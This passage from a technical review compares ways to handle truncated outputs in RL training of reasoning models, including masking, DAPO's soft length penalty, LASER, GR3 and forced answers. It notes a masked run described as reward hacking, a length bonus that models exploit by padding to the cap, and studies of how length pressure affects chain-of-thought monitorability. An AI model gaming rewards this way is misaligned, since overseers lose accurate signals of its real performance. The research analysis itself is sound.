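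He and colleagues tested both versions of masking against a run without it. All three runs used the same 7B starting model and 8K cap as the first training stage described earlier, with 256 prompts per batch and 16 outputs per prompt. They hoped masking would make training improve the answers themselves, not just teach the model to finish more often.

| | No masking | Removed before averaging | Removed after averaging |
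|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate | fell | rose | between the other two |
| Accuracy over all training outputs | rose | fell | rose |
| Accuracy of finished outputs | dropped sharply early on | rose | dropped sharply early on |
| AIME 2024 accuracy with a 32K limit | same | same | same |

In the run that removed truncated outputs before averaging, accuracy among finished outputs rose, but fewer outputs finished and the overall share of right answers fell, as the formula predicts. In the earlier example, 60% of outputs finished and 42% of all outputs were right. If only 50% finish but 78% of those are right, the overall figure drops to 39%, although the training objective has improved. He et al. describe the run's result as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better.

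The run that removed truncated outputs after averaging gave results between those of the other two. This fits the calculation above, in which that version puts partial pressure on the model to finish.

The test with a 32K limit matters most for a cap that only saves computation, because few outputs reach that limit. If the higher accuracy among finished outputs had reflected better reasoning, it should have appeared in that test too, but it didn't. The model may instead have left more of its weaker attempts unfinished. Another possible cause, which He and colleagues suggest, is that masking shrank the effective batch as truncation increased, so the model had less to learn from.

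He et al. left masking out of their final method. The run without masking was just as accurate and produced much shorter outputs, and the wrong labels did no visible lasting harm in later stages.

### Four caps in a row

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison from Nvidia. The team started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then trained it on mathematics in four stages with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. In each stage they ran GRPO twice from the same starting model, once with masking and once with a negative reward for truncated outputs. All tests on AIME allowed 32K tokens.

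Masking clearly helped in the 8K stage, where the cap initially truncated about 30% of outputs. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking was better. The researchers then retested both models from the 32K stage with a 64K limit. The table includes LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although the training problems in these stages were all mathematical.

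| Last training stage | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With masking | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without masking | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With masking | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without masking | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. The AIME scores average 64 attempts per problem, and Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of such an average at 0.7 points on AIME 2024. For the difference between two scores, this gives about 1 point, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be chance. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing, but it comes from a single training run for each method. (By the same estimate, *DAPO*'s 6 points are too many to blame on the sampling of test answers, although a second training run could still have turned out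 differently.)

Liu and colleagues say the reversal at 32K happened because the model trained without masking wrote shorter outputs, which fit the limit more often. The 64K results partly support this. At 64K, the gap halved on AIME 2024 and shrank from 1.2 points to 0.3 on AIME 2025. But it did not shrink on LiveCodeBench v6, so finishing within the limit can't be the whole explanation.

According to Liu and colleagues, DeepCoder, an earlier project on training models to write code, found that masking helps a model make use of longer limits in testing. Liu and colleagues' own masked model did gain more than their other model from the move to 64K on three of the four tests, such as 2.2 points against 1.6 on AIME 2024. But it still scored lower on all four, and it may have gained more simply because it needed more room.

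The pattern across the four stages also has more than one possible cause. As the cap went up, fewer outputs were likely to reach it, so masking would have excluded fewer of them. Liu and colleagues also used harder problems in later stages, and each stage after the first began with a model that had already trained with masking. Comparing all four caps on the same model and problems would isolate the effect of the cap.

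It is harder to explain why masking helped at 8K for Nvidia but not for Skywork. Both teams trained models of the same size and tested them on AIME with 32K tokens. The Nvidia model started out stronger, and its first training stage used relatively easy problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 solves in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. More of its truncated outputs might therefore have reached a right answer with more tokens, which would make a negative reward more damaging. Neither team reports how often the truncated outputs would have been right.

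### Outputs that repeat themselves

Masking might also matter less at a high cap because of what the truncated outputs contain. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a study from Alibaba and several universities, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and its base version with caps of about 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking improved accuracy substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000.

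The researchers checked how many truncated outputs were stuck in repetition. Their program searched backwards from the cut for repeated text and counted an output as stuck if the repetition passed a set threshold. Stuck outputs made up a larger share of those truncated at 20,000 tokens than of those truncated at 8,000, where more contained reasoning that was long but not stuck. A reward of 0 is therefore wrong more often at the lower cap, so masking can remove more errors there.

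The same check supported masking for the instruction-tuned model. During training without masking, stuck outputs made up a growing share of the truncated ones. With masking, the share fell and stayed low. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model became better at producing EOS because training no longer penalised unfinished reasoning as if it were wrong.

There is another possible explanation, because the measure is the share of truncated outputs that are stuck, not the share of all outputs. If 8 of 10 truncated outputs are stuck, the figure is 80%. If masking lets outputs grow longer and the cap then cuts off another 10 that are not stuck, the figure falls to 40%, although 8 outputs are still stuck. This is plausible at the 20,000-token cap, where masked training did lead to longer outputs. Measuring the share of all outputs that got stuck would settle the question.

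Masking may also have removed some misplaced rewards. Liu and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes gave the right answer and then kept writing aimlessly until they reached the cap. Their verifier found the answer and gave these outputs a reward of 1. If one of the three truncated outputs in the group of eight were like this, four of the eight would have a reward of 1, and each would get an advantage of +1. GRPO would then reinforce thousands of tokens of aimless text. Masking prevents this, but so does a verifier that rewards only outputs that end with EOS.

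The effect on length also depended on the cap. Compared with ordinary training, masking led to longer outputs with a cap of 20,000 tokens and shorter ones with a cap of 8,000. Masking removes the penalty for running into the cap, but GRPO can still push towards shorter outputs if the right answers among the finished outputs are shorter than the wrong ones.

### No pressure to finish

The blogger kalomaze objects to masking on principle in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, arguing that training should discourage behaviour developers don't want and that masking does nothing to discourage overlong outputs. The model still produces these outputs in use, where nobody filters them out, and kalomaze calls this a systematic bias between training and use.

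According to kalomaze, the bias affects hard problems most because they tend to need the longest reasoning. If the cap truncates 80% of the outputs for a hard prompt and 5% for an easy one, masking leaves about 3 of 16 outputs for the hard prompt and 15 of 16 for the easy one. The model then learns mostly from problems it can already solve with short outputs.

kalomaze considers one reply. A developer can combine masking with a soft length penalty, which makes outputs shorter until almost none reach the cap. The mask then rarely applies, and the outputs used in training are nearly the same as those the model produces. kalomaze accepts that this could work in the best case but points out that the penalty may be too weak to have this effect. Many public implementations of DAPO also leave out the penalty, so that only the mask remains.

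The essay quotes the verl documentation to show that even DAPO's best run did not use masking. It criticizes the word "overlapping" because masking and the length penalty work differently. The quotation omits the end of the sentence, which limits the overlap to learning from the longest outputs. The documentation therefore claims less than the equivalence kalomaze warns against. But the two techniques do differ, since the penalty gives the model a reason to write less and the mask does not.

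Skywork's results support the objection for the version that removes truncated outputs before averaging. That version puts no direct pressure on the model to finish, and the truncation rate rose. The objection is weaker for removal after averaging, which keeps some of the pressure. kalomaze criticizes this version too, because truncated outputs affect the average but are left out of the update, which biases the advantages of the remaining outputs. That is true, but the same bias still favours finishing, so a developer who wants unbiased advantages among the finished outputs has to give up that pressure.

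The argument also assumes that the model will face a similar cap in use. If outputs can be four times as long in use, many of the masked outputs would have finished, and scoring them as failures also creates a mismatch with use. kalomaze's point about hard problems still applies in that case. But scoring truncated outputs as wrong has a similar problem, because the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the outputs for it score 0.

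### The Open-R1 runs

kalomaze's main example is Open-R1, a project in which Hugging Face tried to reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1 in public. Masking was on the list of planned experiments in Hugging Face's *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*. The list also proposed adding it to the company's training library, TRL, as an option called "mask_truncated_completions".

According to the posts that kalomaze quotes, the team came to regard masking as essential for stability, especially when the program made several updates from the same batch. The team then found that rewards rose while test results got worse. They suspected that the training problems differed too much from the test problems, in kind or in difficulty. This was plausible, since difficulty varied a lot between experiments. The baseline runs in Weights & Biases' *R1-Zero-like training for math* each used about 25,000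 problems, drawn from a whole collection or from only its medium or hard problems.

The team later announced a different explanation. With 128 prompts per batch instead of 32, the collapse in test results went away. kalomaze doubts that this settles the matter and reads the team's graphs as follows:

| Label in the graphs | 32 prompts | 64 prompts | 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | not listed | collapsed | had not collapsed yet |
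| AIME 2024 | collapsed | had not collapsed yet | perhaps starting to collapse |

If batch size alone explained the results, the run with 128 prompts should have been the most stable in both rows. But even kalomaze is uncertain about the last entry, and the essay acknowledges that too many things changed between runs to prove that masking was responsible.

The two explanations are also compatible, because masking reduces the number of outputs that contribute to an update. If it removes 40% of them, a batch of 32 prompts has about as many usable outputs as an unmasked batch of 19, and a larger batch makes up for the loss. He and colleagues suspected a similar shortage in their own masked run. But 32 prompts may be too few even without masking. Running the same small batch without the mask would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither the quoted posts nor the essay reports such a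 run. Open-R1 is therefore weak evidence against masking, although it does show that rising training rewards are no proof that a masked run is going well.

### A run with too little left to learn from

Verma (2026), in the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes turning on mask_truncated_completions, the option Open-R1 had proposed for TRL, because other guides recommended it. The reward then stopped rising. A large share of the model's outputs were long for good reason and regularly reached the cap, so the mask removed most of the batch. Each group was left with too few outputs to include both right and wrong answers.

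Suppose a prompt has eight outputs, the cap truncates each with a probability of 75%, and each finished output has a 50% chance of being right. If the program removes truncated outputs before averaging, a group is useful only if it still contains at least one right answer and one wrong one. The chance of this is 41%, compared with 99% without truncation. If truncated outputs count as wrong instead, a single right answer is enough, and 66% of groups are useful.

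Removing truncated outputs after averaging also gives a figure of 66%, because a lone right answer among them still gets a positive advantage. Verma's explanation therefore best fits removal before averaging. The explanation is Verma's own diagnosis of one run, without a truncation rate or test scores, but the mechanism is simple and the arithmetic supports it.

Verma solved the problem by raising the cap so that long outputs could finish. The guide recommends masking only when truncation is unusual and tracking what share of each batch the mask removes. On the loss curve, a run that loses most of its data looks the same as one in which the model can't learn the task.

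### When the premises hold

When truncation interrupts reasoning that could still lead to a right answer, it is unclear whether the finished output would have been correct. There is much less doubt if the output is stuck in repetition or has already stated its answer. If users will face the same length limit, it hardly matters whether a longer output would have been correct, because they would receive the truncated one.

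Masking truncated outputs is better than giving them a reward of 0 when they would have been right about as often as finished ones. Developers can check this by letting a sample of truncated outputs continue. Continuing 100 outputs from 8K to 32K tokens takes at most about 2.5 million tokens, whereas a single training step with 128 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt can use up to 17 million at a cap of 8K. If the continued outputs are right far less often than finished ones, a reward of 0 reflects their correctness better than masking does.

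Masking truncated outputs does little harm when few outputs reach the cap, or when something else encourages the model to finish and enough mixed groups remain. At a truncation rate of 1%, masking is safe but changes almost nothing. At 30% or 40%, it can correct many wrong labels, as it seems to have done in Nvidia's first stage, but it can also push the truncation rate higher, as it did in Skywork's run. A truncation rate that keeps rising under masking is a reason to raise the cap or score truncated outputs again.

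## Penalties that grow as the cap approaches

Masking truncated outputs gives a model no incentive to finish before the cap. Scoring them as wrong does give it one, but a right answer that ends one token before the cap still earns the full reward. A soft length penalty starts before the cap and grows as an output gets closer to it, so it also lowers the reward of finished outputs near the cap, including those with the right answer.

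### DAPO's formula

The penalty in *DAPO* has two settings: a maximum length, L_max, and the width of the zone below it in which the penalty grows, L_cache. For an output of L tokens, the penalty is

- 0 if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max
- −1 if L > L_max

The program adds this penalty to the correctness reward of 1 or −1. The DAPO team set L_max to 20,480 tokens, the same as the length cap, and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. A right answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway between that point and the cap, so its reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

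| Output | Length (tokens) | Correctness | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finished, right | up to 16,384 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finished, right | 18,432 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finished, right | 20,480 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Finished, wrong | up to 16,384 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Finished, wrong | 18,432 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Truncated, no answer | 20,480 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The last line of the formula never applies with these settings. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so no output is longer, and the middle line already gives −1 at exactly 20,480. The last line would matter only if a developer let generation run past L_max.

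A right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1, so the length penalty cannot rank a wrong answer above a right one, but it does change the advantages. Suppose one of the three right answers in the earlier group of eight has 18,432 tokens and the other finished outputs stay below 16,384.

| Outputs | Advantage with a hard cut | Advantage with the soft penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
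| 2 right, below 16,384 tokens | +1.29 | +1.35 |
| 1 right, 18,432 tokens | +1.29 | +0.95 |
| 2 wrong, below 16,384 tokens | −0.77 | −0.25 |
| 3 truncated | −0.77 | −1.05 |

The long right answer still becomes more likely, though less so than the short ones. The penalty affects the finished wrong answers more. Their negative advantage shrinks by two thirds because the truncated outputs now score even lower, so training discourages these wrong answers less. The penalty also strengthens the incentive to finish.

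This penalty can favour stopping too soon. A right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, and each token in the penalty zone subtracts 1/4,096 of a point. Once an output has reached 16,384 tokens, another 2,048 tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points, or about one percentage point for every 82 tokens. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward than an output that runs into the cap.

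If users will face the same cap, a right answer of 18,432 tokens is as useful as a shorter one, so the deduction understates its value. The deduction may still be worth having as a safety margin, because output lengths vary at random and a model that usually stops near the cap will sometimes hit it. If the cap only saves computation, the penalty lowers the artificial limit to 16,384 tokens and makes it less abrupt.

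### The same penalty with other constants

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) used DAPO's penalty to train Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. The model can run draft queries and inspect the results in up to eight turns. The output cap is 8,000 tokens, and the penalty starts at 6,000.

The penalty is also much weaker than DAPO's. It grows to −0.5 at the cap, and the program multiplies it by 0.1, so the largest deduction should be 0.05, though the paper's list of reward components gives it as 0.1. Even 0.1 is only 5% of the 2 points that a query earns for returning the right result, whereas DAPO's largest deduction is half the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

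Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the BIRD database benchmark from 71.2% to 73.7%. Kakkar and colleagues tested the effects of the training stages, the database tools and the model's size, but did not compare runs with and without the length penalty. Training can therefore succeed with a weak soft penalty, but it is unclear whether the penalty helped. The evidence from DAPO is also limited, because its 3-point gain may come partly from dropping masking at the same time.

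### A hard cut as one kind of length reward

A hard cut and a soft penalty look like different techniques, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write both kinds of reward in one form:

reward = C + λ × S

C is the part for correctness, S depends on length, and λ controls when and how strongly length counts.

| Method | C | λ | S |
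|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | 0 | 1 | the usual reward up to the target length, a fixed low reward beyond it |
| L1-Exact | the usual reward | 1 | a deduction proportional to the distance from a requested length |
| Kimi k1.5 | the usual reward | 1 | from 0.5 for the shortest output in the group to −0.5 for the longest; never positive for a wrong answer |
| LASER | the usual reward | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | a bonus of 0.5 up to the target length |

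DAPO's penalty also fits this form, with the usual reward as C, 1 as λ and the deduction as S. With a hard cut, correctness counts only if the output is short enough, so C is 0 and S must contain the whole reward.

Liu and colleagues derived their method, LASER, from this comparison. They objected that a hard cut treats a long right answer exactly like a wrong one. Their usual rewards are 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and LASER raises the reward to 1.5 only when a right answer is short. The actual cap is 16,384 tokens, well above the target length, so truncation is rare.

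DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained with hard cuts, LASER and some other length rewards, and the resulting models were tested on four sets of mathematics problems. The table compares the hard cuts with LASER.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Hard cut at 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 | 19.2% | 2,481 |
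| Hard cut at 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 57.1% | 2,895 | 29.2% | 4,815 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 58.7% | 3,636 | 31.0% | 5,915 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 | 31.5% | 6,589 |

The fairest comparison is between the hard cut at 8,192 tokens and LASER with a target of 2,048, because the trained models write answers of almost the same average length. LASER was 1.8 points more accurate overall and 4.4 points more accurate on AIME. Each result comes from a single training run. LASER's runs could also use up to twice as many tokens per output, so part of the advantage may come from more computation.

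The hard cut may also have done badly because of the training method used with it. DLER, described earlier, found that a hard cut worked about as well as more elaborate length rewards once its other changes to GRPO were in place. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) retested published 7-billion-parameter models from LASER and DLER, and neither clearly beat the other. On AIME 2024, the LASER model, trained with the LASER-DE variant, scored 51.7% with an average of 4,931 tokens, and DLER's scored 49.5% with 3,272. On the easier MATH500, DLER's was slightly ahead, at 93.2% against 92.4%, with similar lengths.

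The retest results for LASER-DE are also less favourable than those in the original paper, which reported that training raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 55.8%. In the retest, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one, which scored 52.4%, though training still greatly reduced output length.

### Rewards for longer output

The opposite mistake is to reward length. Longer reasoning often goes with better results on hard problems, so some researchers have added a bonus for it. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced a reward of this kind from an earlier project:

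reward = L / L_max + correctness

A right answer earns 1 for correctness and a wrong one earns 0. With a cap of 3,072 tokens, the length bonus brings the total to about 1.2 for a right answer of 600 tokens and to 1 for a truncated output with no answer. A model that is right half the time at 600 tokens averages only 0.7, so it would earn more by writing anything until it reached the cap. By step 54 of training, the cap truncated 52.9% of outputs, and accuracy had dropped severely. Reward models that prefer longer text create similar pressure, but this reward had no EOS penalty to counteract it at the cap.

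Xin and colleagues replaced the linear bonus with one that rises and then falls as the output gets longer. With their default setting, it peaks at 1 for an output half as long as the cap, returns to 0 at about 2,620 tokens and reaches −1 at the cap. They combined this with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer, without checking whether the answer was right, and the truncation rate stayed low.

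A 7-billion-parameter model trained in this way averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% for one trained on correctness. More than half of that gap comes from AIME 2024, where the difference was two problems out of 30. Across six models, each of the two rewards scored higher on three. Rewarding length and format can therefore replace a verifier surprisingly well in some cases, perhaps because these models could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to present a complete solution.

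The position of the peak mattered only at the extremes. Average accuracy stayed between 55.4% and 57.4% with the peak anywhere from 40% to 80% of the cap. When the peak was at the cap, outputs quickly grew until truncation became a problem again. When it was at 10% of the cap, or about 300 tokens, outputs kept shrinking, and accuracy rose at first and then fell.

### Hard problems and easy problems

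A fixed length threshold affects hard problems most because their answers tend to be longer. Before training, more than 75% of the small DeepSeek model's AIME answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its MATH500 answers. In the LASER paper's experiments, a hard cut at 4,096 tokens reduced the number of correct answers by about a third on AIME but by only 7% on MATH500.

Comparing each output with others for the same prompt avoids the need for a fixed threshold. However, Li and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps and found that one such penalty, which applies only to right answers, caused most of its harm on easier problems.

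| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy | Length (tokens) | MATH500 accuracy | Length (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO without length pressure | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Hard cut at 4K | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Hard cut at 8K | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Group-relative penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Group-relative penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
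| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

GRPO's normalization may explain why a weight of only 0.01 did so much harm. When all eight outputs in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of length. If seven outputs score 1 and a longer one loses 0.5, the longer one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The advantages are the same if it loses only 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Easy prompts often produce groups in which every answer is right, so even a tiny penalty can keep shortening those answers until some become wrong.

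Full DAPO avoids this case because dynamic sampling removes such groups, whatever the lengths of their outputs. Its penalty also applies only above 16,384 tokens, so shortening an output further earns no extra reward. Plain GRPO with a length penalty lacks the first safeguard, and has the second only if the penalty includes a similar flat section.

GR3, the method that Li and colleagues propose, multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of adding a penalty:

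reward = R / (1 + α × L / average length in the group)

R is the usual reward, and α is 0.33. A right answer of average length scores 0.75, and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so giving up early earns nothing. GR3 requires rewards that are never negative. If a wrong answer had a reward of −1, as in DAPO, multiplying it by the length factor would make a long wrong answer score higher than a short one. GR3 also needs to leave out groups in which all answers are right, since length would again be the only difference between the answers.

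LASER-D extends LASER by setting different target lengths for easy, medium and hard prompts. It sorts prompts by how many of their sampled answers are right and updates the targets during training. Each target is the shortest length expected to fit at least one right answer. With eight samples per prompt, the calculation assumes six right answers for an easy prompt, so the target only has to fit a sixth of the outputs. For a hard prompt, it assumes one right answer, so the target has to fit all of them. With a minimum target of 4,096 tokens, the small model's AIME accuracy was 34.2%, up from 31.0% with LASER, and its outputs were slightly shorter.

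### What happens to the written reasoning

Length pressure changes what a model writes as well as how much. During training with a LASER variant, backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10% of the reasoning steps that GPT-4.1 mini identified. The shares of checking results and trying several cases stayed about the same. Since accuracy did not fall, much of the lost backtracking was probably unnecessary.

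The missing steps may still matter to people who use the written reasoning to oversee a model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with a soft length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and for how easily a person could follow it. The table shows the geometric mean of the two ratings.

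| Test | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell steadily but stayed high. The fall was largest on GPQA-Diamond, which is closest to the training questions. Longer training under the penalty made the reasoning look less complete on all three tests, though a judge that tends to equate length with completeness could exaggerate the effect.

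Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three kinds of length pressure (a hard cut, a length requested in the prompt, and the group-relative reward from Kimi k1.5) on three models. They first measured how much a model's reasoning helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. The score is the share of prediction errors that the reasoning removes. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the score is 33%.

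This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and no explanation can make inconsistent answers predictable. Changes in the score correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The hard cut shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without lowering the score, and the group-relative reward shortened it by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

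In a second test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading influence to the question, such as a hint about the user's opinion or a claim that most doctors favour a certain diagnosis. A monitor given only the reasoning had to detect whether the influence had changed the answer. Shortening the reasoning made detection worse only when the reasoning became very short compared with the original model's.

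The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. A model can acknowledge a user's opinion in one sentence, which is easier to keep in a short text than a complete derivation that may take thousands of tokens. Both studies also compare trained models with their starting points, so some of the changes could come from the additional training. A run with the same questions and correctness reward but no length pressure would separate the two effects.

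## Deliberate early stops, forced endings and partial credit

A soft length penalty changes the reward near the cap, but an output that reaches the cap still stops without an answer. Other methods change how or when outputs are cut off. Some make sure the verifier has an answer to score when an output reaches the cap. Others stop or trim an output well below the cap because the remaining tokens are unlikely to be useful.

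### Three problems in one output

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, put three mathematics problems in each prompt. The model solves them in order within a single output capped at 8,000 tokens. The verifier checks each answer separately, and the accuracy reward is the number of correct answers divided by three. A problem the model never reaches counts as wrong, but earlier correct answers keep their credit.

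Their example has four outputs for the same three problems, and the length cap cuts off all four before they finish. The values in the last column are divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO.

| Output | Right answers before the cut | Accuracy reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 | +1.41 |
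| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Training makes output 3 more likely and output 1 less likely, although neither finished. If each output had covered only one problem and been cut off before the answer, all four rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

Partial credit helps only if the rewards within a group differ. If all four outputs had exactly one right answer, every advantage would be 0. Yang and colleagues give the chance that a group of S independent outputs contains a difference:

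1 − (p₀^S + p₁^S + p₂^S + p₃^S)

where p₀ is the probability that an output has no right answers, p₁ that it has one, and so on. If the probabilities of zero, one and two right answers are 25%, 50% and 25%, a group of four is useful 93% of the time. If they are 5%, 90% and 5%, it is useful only 34% of the time. The average reward is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking the share of groups in which the accuracy rewards differ.

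All four outputs are truncated, so a program that masks truncated outputs would discard the whole group and lose this signal, including the two right answers in output 3. The program has to keep at least the part of an output that earned the reward. It is less clear what to do with the unfinished part. If it stays in, GRPO also reinforces output 3's unfinished attempt at the third problem, which may have been going badly.

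The shared cap discourages needless length without a penalty on tokens. Extra checking doesn't lower the reward if all three answers still fit. But if it raises the chance of solving the first problem by 10 percentage points and leaves no room for a third answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward falls by (0.6 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.17. The order of the problems also matters, because a long first solution can use up the space for the other two.

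Yang and colleagues trained two models based on Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary GRPO with one problem per output and a 32,000-token cap, training used 82% fewer tokens per step for the smaller model and 79% fewer for the larger one. During the larger model's training, the accuracy reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51 while the average output shrank from 6,867 tokens to 5,034. In tests with one problem per prompt, average accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger one.

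These accuracy figures compare each model with its own starting point, so they don't show whether training with fewer tokens per step improves accuracy as much as GRPO with the 32,000-token cap. Such training also may not need fewer tokens in total to reach a given accuracy. A run with one problem per output and a similarly short cap would show how much of the benefit comes from partial credit.

### Asking for an answer at the limit

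The generation software can interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer instead of cutting the output off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use this method in ScaleRL, a training recipe run for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their standard setup allows about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserts "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now", followed by the marker that closes the reasoning. The random position is meant to help the model cope with different lengths.

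Forcing an answer from a truncated output gives the verifier something to check. In the earlier group of eight, the three truncated outputs each had an advantage of −0.77. If the software had forced an answer from each and one had been correct, four of the eight outputs would have been correct, and the newly correct one would have had an advantage of +1.

Forcing an answer also weakens the incentive to finish unaided. Suppose finished outputs are right 60% of the time and forced answers 45% of the time. Finishing unaided then adds 0.15 to the expected reward, compared with 0.60 when truncated outputs score 0.

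Khatri and colleagues compared the interruption with a version of DAPO's length penalty that applies only to correct answers, starts at 12,000 tokens and reaches −1 at 14,000. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours with each method, and the penalty did not improve performance over the interruption. They also fitted a curve to each run to estimate the accuracy it would approach with much more training, and the two estimates agreed within the 0.02 margin of error.

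Interruptions don't prevent all truncation, because the model can keep writing until it runs out of room for the solution. Khatri and colleagues often found rising truncation rates in runs that became unstable. With 768 outputs per batch, a rate of 10% to 15% typically led to a decline in performance that did not reverse without intervention.

| Run | Batch size | Truncation rate | Stable? |
|---|---:|---|---|
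| Early baseline, 8 billion parameters | 768 | above 10% after about 3,500 GPU-hours | no |
| ScaleRL, same model | 768 | below 5% for over 90% of training | yes |
| ScaleRL, same model | 2,048 | up to about 7% | yes |
| ScaleRL, same model, 34,000-token limit | 768 | about 4% briefly, then below 2% | yes |
| ScaleRL, larger Llama 4 model | not given | below 2% | yes |

The early baseline also used interruptions, so they can't be the only reason for ScaleRL's low rates. ScaleRL also uses a different loss and calculates token probabilities more precisely, and each of these changes kept earlier runs stable for longer.

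Khatri and colleagues attribute the instability to the loss of usable outputs, which would also explain why a larger batch tolerated more truncation. But losing 15% of 768 outputs still leaves 653, and a ScaleRL run with a batch of only 512 had nearly the same estimated final accuracy as the standard one. So a smaller batch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rising truncation may partly be a symptom of the instability, since a deteriorating model may produce longer outputs. Either way, it is a useful warning sign, and Khatri and colleagues advise developers to monitor it closely.

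### What a forced answer measures

Interrupting a model and asking for its answer can separate its ability to solve a problem from its ability to finish in time. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, tests several versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of right answers for three of these versions.

| Version | Forced after 1,000 tokens | Forced after 16,000 tokens | Not forced, 32,000 tokens |
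|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncompressed | 74.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Compressed to 0.52 GB (Rec-h2) | 40.6 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Compressed to 0.78 GB (Q2_K) | 41.4 | 41.4 | 27.8 |

The 0.52 GB version scores 11 points higher than the 0.78 GB one when answers aren't forced. Forcing answers removes this lead, so the smaller version was ahead only because it finished more often.

Forced answers are an imperfect measure of the reasoning before them. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, tested seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 76.9% accuracy when they could finish and 71.7% when the software forced an answer after 1,500 tokens. With no reasoning, forced answers were still right 53.4% of the time. Training that rewards correct forced answers could therefore reward reasoning that contributed little to them. Lucky guesses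 should be rarer on mathematics problems without answer choices.

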